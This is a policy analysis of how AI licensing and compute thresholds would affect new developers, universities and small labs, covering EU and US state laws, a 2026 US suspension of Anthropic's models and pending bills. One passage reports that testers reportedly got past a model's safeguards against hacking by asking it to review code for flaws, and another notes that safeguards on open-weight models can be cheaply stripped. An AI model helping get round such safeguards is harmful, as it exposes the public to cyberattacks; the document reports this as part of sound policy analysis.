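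Xian's reply omits that Anthropic first released Fable 5 in June, before the government made it suspend the model, so Moonshot could have had a few more days of access. Distillation can also improve a nearly finished model, which takes much less time than training a new one. Still, a few weeks of access to Fable could not account for most of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

The security standard in a licence could have required OpenAI and Anthropic to verify their customers and watch for mass copying. Both companies already had commercial reasons to do this, so a licence might have added little. Cutting off foreigners entirely would have been more effective but very damaging. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two strongest models. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Anthropic could not tell its users' nationalities in real time,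 so it withdrew the models from everyone. The next day the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model and advertised that customers in any country could use it.

### Would founders have moved abroad?

An American licence could have led founders to start companies or train their models abroad. Safe Superintelligence could have moved most easily, since it already had an office in Israel and no American sales to lose.

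xAI would have found it harder. If it had built a data centre abroad as fast as the one in Memphis, it would have saved only about two months compared with a six-month wait for a licence, but more than a year compared with an eighteen-month wait. It would still have needed a deployment licence to offer Grok to Americans. The government could also have refused to let the chips leave. In November 2025 xAI announced plans for a large data centre in Saudi Arabia, and the chips for a project like that need American export approval. Congress could have closed the gap further by making the licence apply to American companies wherever they train.

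A company can also train its models abroad without relocating. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had used GB300 chips in Thailand, though the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell those chips to Chinese companies. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that American officials had spent months examining whether Chinese companies were getting advanced chips through foreign subsidiaries. If the allegation is true, a rule that covers the sale of chips but not their rental abroad is easy to get around, and so would be a licence that covered only training in the United States.

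### A licence shared by several countries

If France had required the same licence as the United States, Mistral could not have avoided it by training in Europe. In August 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international body that would certify countries, instead of companies, if their AI regulation met a common standard. Member countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries and stop exporting chips to those countries. This might have worked because so few countries control the supply of advanced chips. Nvidia designs them in the United States, TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, and the most advanced machines for making them come from ASML in the Netherlands. Together these countries could have offered China access to chips in return for licensing its developers.

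France would have been hard to persuade. In November 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding European rules for general-purpose models, partly to protect companies like Mistral. An agreement without China would also have put Mistral at a disadvantage, because it would have had to pay for compliance while DeepSeek did not.

Members would also have had to detect secret training runs. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about ten thousand H100s for most of a year, or a larger cluster for less time, and a site like that is difficult to hide. Inspectors would have been much less likely to find a cluster like the one DeepSeek used for V3, so an agreement with a low threshold would have been harder to enforce.

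China already had a review system to build on. More than 700 models had completed its filing process by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Agreeing on tests for catastrophic risks and letting foreigners check the results would be harder. Chan reports some cooperation in 2026, including an American proposal for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. In October Beijing also proposed restricting exports of certain advanced AI models. If it applied those restrictions to open weights, they would do more than an American licence could to keep DeepSeek's next model out of the United States.

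## Would a licence have shut out universities and small labs?

A licence that applied only above 10^25 FLOP would have left universities, nonprofits and small labs free to train models, because none of them is known to have trained one that large. A threshold of 10^23 or 10^24 FLOP would have covered several of their best-known models, and compliance could have cost more than the training did. Even a high threshold could have hurt researchers indirectly, by keeping large companies from publishing their models' weights. A high threshold would also have become harder to maintain, because the compute needed to match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP falls each year.

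### The case that licensing hurts small developers

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, mostly lawyers and computer scientists at Stanford, argue in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024) that the work a licence requires before and after release "may be prohibitively costly for smaller developers". They also expect more and more models to meet any fixed test for needing a licence, as small models catch up with large ones and more people learn how to build them.

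Much of what the public knows about large models comes from outside researchers and open projects. Guha and colleagues argue that if registration rules slow this work, the regulator will learn less about the models it is supposed to control. They think licensing would have worse side effects. In an earlier summary, Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), they warned that a licence could burden "less-resourced actors", hinder useful safety research and leave the market to a few rich companies.

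Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that academics, companies and nonprofits should all build and test the most advanced models, because a varied group would find more of the risks. If thousands of apps depend on one company's model, a flaw in that model affects all of them. They also doubt that a government could enforce a licence. They cite Falcon, then one of the best open models, which took only 384 Nvidia A100 chips and 60 days to train. They estimate that this cost less than $1 million.

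Narayanan and Kapoor argue against non-proliferation, a policy under which only certain companies may build advanced models. That is closer to a cap on numbers than to a standards-based licence. Falcon is also a poor example to use against a licence with a high threshold. If its chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed, training took about 2.5 × 10^23 operations, a fortieth of a 10^25 threshold. A government would have struggled to find every model like Falcon, but that threshold would have exempted such models.

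Defenders of compute thresholds see sparing universities and small labs as one of the approach's main advantages. The largest models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a rule aimed at them "would automatically exempt smaller developers", according to *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

### What universities and small labs have trained

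The table lists some of the largest and best-known models that universities and small labs trained from scratch. The compute figures come from the usual formula of six operations per active parameter per token.

| Model | Developer | Released | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI, then a volunteer group | February 2022 | 20 billion | 0.47 trillion | 5.6 × 10^22 | 0.6% |
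| BLOOM | BigScience, about 1,000 researchers using a French public supercomputer | July 2022 | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10^23 | 4% |
| OLMo 2 32B | Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit | March 2025 | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 12% |
| Apertus 70B | Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre | September 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% |
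| Trinity Large | Arcee AI, a small American company | January 2026 | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | 13% |

None of these models would have needed a licence at a threshold of 10^25 training operations, and the largest used about 6 per cent of 10^26. Apertus is the only one near the lower threshold. The Swiss universities would have crossed it if they had trained the same model on about 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, so a successor could easily need a licence. They could train at this scale because they share a national machine with about 10,000 Nvidia chips.

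Broader counts show the same gap. All 33 models above 10^25 that Epoch AI had found by mid-2025 came from companies. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) counts 81 models above 10^23 by the end of March 2024. Companies developed 71 of them, universities two, companies and universities together six, and government institutions two.

Few academics could have attempted a run of this size. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four chips for days at a time, and 85 per cent had no money to rent more. Seventeen per cent said they ran pre-training, the main stage of training a general-purpose model, on models with fewer than a billion parameters. Four A100s would take about six years to reach 10^23 FLOP and more than 600 years to reach 10^25.

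Khandelwal and colleagues found their respondents partly through Twitter and Slack, so the sample may not be representative. But *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, found the same typical number: a median of four chips per accepted paper, across thousands of papers from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. This median is probably somewhat too low, since nearly half of the authors whose papers the researchers could check said they had used more chips than they reported.

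Shared university clusters usually contain a few hundred data-centre chips, according to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a National Science Foundation workshop. Three hundred A100s running for a month would perform about 10^23 operations, but other researchers would have to wait while one project used them all.

The price of chips had already shut universities out of frontier training. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would have cost about $140 million at 2024 rental prices. The US government has started to share computing power more widely, but not on that scale. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that a pilot programme supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run the programme's permanent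 successor.

### Which rules would have covered them

A regulator could still have covered small developers by choosing a different rule.

| Rule | Which of their models it would have covered |
|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^26 or 10^25 FLOP | None |
| Capability similar to GPT-4's | None until about the end of 2025 |
| Training compute above 10^24 FLOP | OLMo 2 32B, Apertus and Trinity Large |
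| Training compute above 10^23 FLOP | All except GPT-NeoX-20B |
| Above 10^25 FLOP, where a fine-tuned model inherits the compute of the original | Large models that they adapted from someone else's |
| Permission to publish weights above 10^25 FLOP | None of their own, but some that they used for research |

The choice between a threshold of 10^23 and one of 10^24 would have mattered most to open projects. Of the 81 models that Rahman and colleagues found, 38 had downloadable weights, and 86 per cent of those 38 fell between the two thresholds. The lower threshold would also have covered a rapidly growing number of models. By May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 that were probably above it.

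At these lower thresholds, Guha and colleagues are right. At $2 per chip-hour, the main training run would have cost about $1.7 million for OLMo 2 32B and about $2.2 million for BLOOM, which took about 1.1 million hours on older A100 chips. The lowest of the three compliance bills estimated earlier was $5 million. Most of that was an application fee, which a regulator could waive for a nonprofit, but the remaining $1 million would still have been more than half the cost of training OLMo 2 32B.

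Few universities could have afforded the full $5 million. Allen and Taufer looked at 146 American universities with the highest level of research activity. In states that receive little federal research money, the median university spent $6.1 million a year on all its computing research, compared with $14.9 million elsewhere. They also point out that researchers at universities with few administrators do more of the paperwork themselves, which takes time from research and teaching. A licence application would have added to that work.

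The security standard would also have been awkward for projects that publish as they go. EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints for each model in its Pythia series so that researchers could study how a model learns. The Allen Institute publishes its training data and code as well as its weights. If developers had to protect their weights until a regulator approved the finished model, both would have had to hold back their checkpoints, although neither was building anything near the frontier. BigScience was a temporary collaboration, so it would first have needed someone to apply on its behalf and accept legal responsibility.

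A capability rule would have affected small developers later. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3, released in November 2025, scored about 85 per cent on MMLU, the multiple-choice test on which GPT-4 had scored 86.4. Training it took no more compute than training OLMo 2 32B. A nonprofit had therefore nearly reached the level of GPT-4, the example Senators Blumenthal and Hawley gave in the framework they had published two years earlier.

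### Fine-tuned models

The Allen Institute might also have needed a licence for Tülu 3 405B if the threshold were 10^25 FLOP. It released the model in January 2025 after fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples, to change its behaviour or improve it at a particular task. Meta had used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1. If the rules counted that compute towards the fine-tuned model, the institute would have needed a licence even though Meta had done most of the training.

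The institute added very little compute to what Meta had used. Its 256 H100 chips could perform about 2.7 × 10^23 operations in a month, less than 1 per cent of Meta's total.

Lawmakers have found ways to exempt such projects. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have treated a fine-tuned model as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Under the European Commission's guidance of July 2025, someone who modifies a model generally becomes responsible for it as a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For Llama 3.1, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly 50 times what the institute's chips could do in a month.

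Neither rule would catch someone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model, because doing so takes far less compute than either limit. This would matter less if the regulator had already tested Meta's original model without its safeguards. The Allen Institute could then go ahead without applying for a licence.

Developers also keep changing their own models, and Guha and colleagues ask how large an update has to be before the developer must apply again. They describe one possible answer from medicine, where the FDA has begun to let makers of AI medical devices list planned updates in their first application. One approval then covers those updates, but not a change in where or on whom a device is used. A licence for a frontier model could cover ordinary fine-tuning in a similar way. This would help a small company that adapts a model for lawyers or doctors, because it could check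 a published list instead of asking the regulator.

### Research on other people's models

Most researchers would never have applied for a licence, but many depend on models from companies that would have. Hao and colleagues found that only 13.3 per cent of the papers they classified were mainly about training models from scratch. Another 36.1 per cent were about adapting finished models and 48.7 per cent about running them. Researchers most often used Meta's Llama models, which have open weights.

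If Meta had kept those weights private, researchers could still have paid to send questions to a model on a company's servers. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* notes that this limits the research they can do. They cannot examine the calculations inside the model or retrain it to see whether its safeguards survive. The company can also change or withdraw the model halfway through an experiment. Some safety research would therefore have suffered even though no safety researcher would have needed a licence.

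How much academic research would have suffered depends on which models' weights went unpublished. If the regulator had banned the release of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, researchers would have lost the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 but kept the 70-billion-parameter version, which Meta trained on about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Few academics could have run the larger one anyway. At the usual two bytes per parameter, it takes up 810 gigabytes of memory, and four of the largest A100s hold only 320. The smaller version takes up 140 gigabytes, so it would fit.

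Better-equipped groups would have lost more. The Allen Institute, for example, could not have made Tülu 3 405B. Results from small models also do not always hold for large ones, so a ban on publishing the largest models would have left the public knowing least about the models that most worried regulators. Guha and colleagues argue that opening a model lets more people misuse it but also lets more people find and report its flaws.

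A capability rule would have threatened more of the models that academics use. An American regulator could have stopped American companies from publishing models as capable as DeepSeek's V3 and R1, but it could not have kept those two off the internet, so researchers in the United States would then have relied even more on Chinese models.

### How a fixed threshold spreads downwards

Falling costs make a threshold cover more developers over time, but the effect depends on whether the threshold is based on compute or capability. Better chips make 10^26 operations cheaper, so more developers can afford a run that size. Better training methods reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given capability, which brings more developers under a capability rule but not under a compute threshold.

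Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, combined the two trends in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024). He projected that the cost of training a model at any given level of capability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years. *Certified Safe* used this projection to forecast that matching a 10^26 FLOP model, which cost more than $150 million in 2024, would cost about $1 million by 2028.

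Chip prices have fallen about as fast as this forecast needs. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023. If better methods also halve the compute needed every eight months (a factor of 2.8 a year), the cost falls by a factor of 1.49 × 2.8, or about 4.2, each year, from $150 million to about $0.5 million after four years. This calculation supports only the chip part of the forecast, because Scharre used almost the same estimate for training methods.

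Two models from 2025 suggest that methods have improved at least as fast as he assumed. xAI's Grok-3, which was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, scored 75.4 per cent on the science test GPQA without extended reasoning. Five months later, Moonshot reported 75.1 per cent for Kimi K2, which it had trained with about a 150th of the compute. At $2 per chip-hour, the compute would cost roughly $640 million for Grok-3 and $4 million for Kimi K2. One test is weak evidence, and xAI had paid heavily to catch up fast, but a forecast of $1 million by 2028 does not look too low.

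A university could find $1 million, so a capability rule fixed at the level of Grok-3 could cover academic projects before the end of the decade. A compute threshold fixed at 10^26 would take longer to cover them. If rental prices fall as fast as chip performance improves, a run that size will cost about $28 million in 2028 and $13 million in 2030. Arcee says it spent about $20 million on its Trinity models, so a well-funded small company might cross the threshold by 2030, but an ordinary university department would not.

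In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its low scenario gave about 10 and 61 for those dates, and its high scenario about 80 and 528. These figures include only notable models with a new training run, so they leave out fine-tuned versions.

The releases known so far fit the low scenario better:

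- By mid-2025, Epoch AI's own list had two models with an estimate above 10^26, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and it called the second estimate speculative.
- In September 2026, Epoch AI still gave Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.
- OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's main training run than for GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI's estimates in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*
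- Developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

The true number could be much higher because, according to the same index, leading developers increasingly withhold the details needed for an estimate. They certainly have the chips for more runs of this size. The largest known data centre, xAI's second in Memphis, could perform 10^26 operations in about two days. The public does not know how many such runs there were, but a regulator that saw every application would.

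A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would make the list longer. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above that level by the end of 2028. Apertus shows that some could come from universities.

### Raise the threshold or lower it?

As the list of covered models grows, a regulator can raise the threshold to keep its attention on the largest. But every increase would exempt models more capable than those it once thought worth licensing. To keep covering the same capability, it would have to lower the threshold instead.

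Both policies in the table start from a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in October 2023. The first halves the threshold every eight months, in line with improvements in training methods. The second multiplies it by five each year, Epoch AI's estimate of how fast training compute for frontier language models has grown since 2020.

| Date | Threshold that tracks capability (FLOP) | Threshold that tracks the largest runs (FLOP) |
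|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| October 2025 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^27 |
| October 2026 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^28 |
| October 2027 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^28 |

If the regulator lowered its compute threshold to track capability, a model like Apertus would need a licence by October 2026. A year later the threshold would be only slightly above the compute used for OLMo 2 32B and Trinity Large. Small developers would then face the costs that Guha and colleagues warned about, even if the original law had exempted them.

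If the regulator raised the threshold in line with the largest runs, it would protect small developers but could miss nearly everyone else. In October 2025 the threshold would have been five times the compute used for Grok 4, which was still the largest known run a year later. Even a fixed threshold could miss strong models. GPT-5 was one of the strongest of 2025, but its main run probably used less than 10^26 FLOP, judging by Epoch AI's estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5.

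Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from falling costs that a threshold would work for "at most" a few years, after which too many people could train such models for anyone to police. Scharre accepts much the same facts but wants regulation anyway. He expects developers without the best chips to reach a given capability two or three years after the leaders, and thinks governments should prepare before that happens. They disagree largely about how useful those years would be. A temporary licence could do lasting good if a government used the time to improve defences against hacking or screen orders for dangerous DNA, but it would only postpone the problem if the government did nothing.

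### Tiers, research exemptions and regular revision

A regulator could set tiers instead of a single threshold. Developers who train a model with between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP might only have to register it and report the results of a few standard tests, while those above 10^26 would need a full licence. For the Allen Institute, this would mean some days of work instead of a $5 million bill. The lower tier's requirements would have to stay light, though. The security scheme that Mitch and colleagues describe starts at 10^23 FLOP, so it would have required a yearly audit even for BLOOM.

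Guha and colleagues suggest trying out the rules in a "regulatory sandbox" before a full licensing regime begins. In a sandbox, companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. Small developers could learn what the tests involve, and officials could find out which ones are needlessly expensive.

A research exemption would be simpler, but lawmakers would have to decide who counts as a researcher. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, exempted accredited colleges and universities doing academic research. It also made any company that bought full rights to a university's model responsible for it, which would stop companies from using universities to avoid the law. The exemption would not have covered the Allen Institute, EleutherAI or BigScience, three of the groups that have done most to open up large models, because they are not universities.

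Publication also complicates an exemption for research. The European Union's AI Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, but once a university posts a model's weights, anyone can use them for any purpose. If the exemption ended at publication, it would do little for open projects, but if it continued, a university could publish a model that the regulator would not let Meta publish. American rules for dangerous pathogens do not exempt university laboratories. A stolen or published model is equally dangerous whoever trained it, so an exemption is easiest to defend for models that are unlikely to be dangerous.

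Once a year, the regulator could look at the strongest open-weight models that had been public for some time without causing serious harm, and exempt any new model that was no more capable. Universities would benefit most, because their models usually trail the best open ones. The Allen Institute could have published OLMo 2 32B without applying for a licence, since stronger models had been available for months. The regulator could also raise its compute threshold each year, while keeping the power to review any model below it that did unusually well on tests of hacking or biology.

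The exemption would depend on officials noticing harm in time. Criminals do not report which model they used, and a dangerous capability may go unnoticed until someone finds out how to elicit it. By the time officials discovered that an old open-weight model was dangerous, they would have exempted every model of similar strength, and people would have downloaded many of them.

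## What have rules already in force done to new developers?

No rule that took effect between August 2025 and December 2026 appears to have stopped a new developer. The European Union and California require safety tests, reports or a published framework, but a company can train and release a model without permission from either. The American government did hold back models made by Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026, but xAI and Thinking Machines released theirs without any known delay.

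### What the laws require

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP for the strictest duties | 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, protect the weights | Publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
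| In force | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The European law is the closest of the three to the standards proposed in 2023. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes "systemic risk" in models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and adds the duties in the table for their developers. A developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission once it knows that a model will pass the threshold, but does not have to wait for a reply. The Commission can later order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, a power similar to revoking a licence, although the Act does not require developers to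 get one.

The Act has had little time to affect anyone. Models already on the market when the duties began on 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The later deadline applies to Mistral Large 2 and Grok-3, and to Grok 4, which xAI released 24 days before the duties began.

Thinking Machines released Inkling after that date, and the model was only just over the threshold. If the company offers Inkling in Europe, it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, since the Act lets a developer rebut the presumption that a model over the threshold does. The company's own safety tests would help support that argument. A licensing law with the same threshold would have required the company to make the argument before it trained the model.

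### Who signed the European code

In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, and Meta refused.

Mistral signed the whole code too, weeks after its chief executive joined other European business leaders in asking for a two-year pause in the Act. DeepSeek and Moonshot were not among the first signatories, but they must still obey the Act if they offer models in Europe.

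xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It complained that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. The Commission allows this, but xAI has to show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

xAI behaved much the same way in California. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) gives 30 December 2025 as its last update, two days before SB 53 took effect, and states that it complies with the law. xAI sued California that same week over a different law, which requires developers to describe their training data. It seems to have minded disclosing its data more than writing safety rules. That is mildly encouraging for a licence based on safety standards, though a company's statement that it complies does not show that it follows its own framework.

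SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliated companies. xAI merged with the social network X in March 2025, so it was almost certainly a "large" developer subject to the full set of duties.

| Entrant | Above the EU's 10^25 FLOP? | Above the states' 10^26 FLOP? | Known response |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Signed one chapter of the code; updated its framework for California |
| Mistral | Probably | No known model | Signed the whole code |
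| DeepSeek | Not with V3 | Not with V3 | Not among the code's first signatories |
| Moonshot | Not with Kimi K2; unknown for Kimi K3 | Not with Kimi K2; unknown for Kimi K3 | Not among the code's first signatories |
| Thinking Machines | Narrowly, with Inkling | No | Published a model card |
| Safe Superintelligence | Unknown | Unknown | None |

None of these companies is known to have paid a fine under the AI Act or SB 53, or to have delayed a model to comply. The absence of European fines means little, because the Commission has had the power to impose them for only four months. In the best-known case of a developer keeping models out of Europe, Meta withheld image-processing versions of Llama in July 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation.

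### An order that ruled out licensing

Since the spring of 2026, the American government had been moving towards checking AI models before release. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. In May the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Tech Policy Press reports that some officials publicly likened the checks they had in mind to an "FDA for AI".

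The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June was milder. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed officials to develop a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. They could also work with officials to select those partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

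### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a limited group. Fable is built on Mythos, with safeguards meant to block access to its hacking abilities. Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about both models.

According to Bloomberg's account, republished by News Times (2026), the letter required Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before giving any foreign national access, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Export law treats access by a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

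The two sides disagree about why this happened. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said that Amazon's experts had found a way around Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic did not take the government's concerns seriously enough. Officials thought the company could have avoided the controls by engaging more with the government. Several people also said the government had told Anthropic beforehand that this release would be the first test of the new order.

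Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued on the day of the letter, describes the workaround as asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which the company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It argued that a standard this strict would "essentially halt all new model deployments". A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials had first asked it to take Fable down within 90 minutes, without giving details.

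The government has not published the technical evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who was right about the danger. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that no other agency had formally reviewed the decision and that none was required to (S&P Global, 2026).

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for future models. DW reports that the department can restore the restrictions if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

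### GPT-5.6 and the case that this was licensing

While Fable was still offline, officials from two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. The administration cleared a wider launch on 7 July, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), and the public got access two days later.

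In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that these events amount to a licensing regime without a law behind it. No single step creates one, he writes, but together they let the administration decide what standard a model must meet, who sees it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's models offline, and Conner thinks it complied with that example in mind. He accepts that acting against Mythos may have been legitimate. His main worry is that a president could use the same power secretly, to punish a critic or to help a company in which his family had invested.

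The administration answers that the system is voluntary. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also described its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. The June order, as written, supports this reading, and no law required OpenAI to wait.

Conner's argument about GPT-5.6 is the stronger one. The developer had a finished model, wanted to release it, and held it back until officials agreed, which is how a deployment licence works. The comparison fits Fable less closely, because the government recalled it after it had gone on sale. Neither case resembles the standards-based licence proposed in 2023, because the developers had no published requirements to check their models against.

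The standard became no clearer in August, when the administration finished the framework that the June order had called for but decided to show the details only to a select group of companies (Forlini, 2026). Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that some people in the industry worried that developers outside the group would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. This is a particular problem for newcomers, which are less likely to be included. Under the order, they can at least ask whether a model they are still developing would be covered.

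### Did the government hold back any entrant?

No public report describes the government holding back an entrant's model. xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5 on 8 July, the day before GPT-5.6 became widely available. A week later Thinking Machines published the weights of its model, Inkling.

The most likely explanation is that their models were weaker. Axios' *Scoop: Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* (2026) reports that Grok trailed its competitors' best models, and Inkling was further behind. The June order targeted models with advanced hacking abilities, so officials had little reason to worry about either. xAI had also agreed in May to let the government test its models, so officials may have looked at Grok 4.5 privately and found nothing to object to.

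Capability explains the restrictions on both Anthropic and OpenAI, though officials may have treated Anthropic more harshly because of a political dispute. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a disagreement over military contracts, and Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers saw the June order as further punishment. Officials also restricted OpenAI, which had no such quarrel with them.

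An entrant that caught up with the leaders would have no such protection and would be less able to withstand the interruption. Anthropic could keep selling its older Claude models while Fable was offline, and a recent funding round had valued it at $965 billion. A start-up with one product would have had nothing to sell for those 18 days. It could survive that, but it might struggle to raise money afterwards if investors could not tell whether the government would interrupt its sales again.

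### The bills before Congress

Congress had several bills in front of it by December 2026 that would give this power a legal basis. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It applied above 10^26 operations, a figure that officials could change, and its duties grew with the size of the developer:

- Large frontier developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report safety incidents.
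- The very largest would also have to hire independent auditors to assess them continually.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license auditors, not developers (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026). Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said the bill focused on only a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Of the entrants, xAI would have been the most likely to reach the upper tiers. A young company with one large model would have had much less to do to comply.

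The original bill would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, which made it unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats. Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan's revised version would leave stronger state laws in place and let the government block dangerous models, but would set no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally backed the revision.

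In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays Reuters' account of the draft, whose text was not public in mid-September. The bill would apply to the most capable models, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. If such a law had been in force between 2023 and 2025, it would not have covered most entrants until they caught up with the leading developers.

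Two proposals from the start of December go further. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues call it a "full-on licensing regime", and it is the closest of the four proposals to the deployment licence of 2023.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and have them test models even before internal use. The testing would therefore cover companies such as Safe Superintelligence that can work for years without a public release. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and a new company could train its first large model in that time.

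None of the four is close to becoming law. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven AI bills passed House committees in the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. That month, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them, and Trump could still veto any that pass.

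### New developers since August 2025

At least three well-funded developers have started since the European duties began:

- Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, founded AMI Labs in Paris. It raised about $1 billion in March 2026.
- David Silver left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence in London, which raised about $1.1 billion the following month.
- Former researchers from Anthropic, xAI and Google founded Humans& in the United States. It raised $480 million in January 2026.

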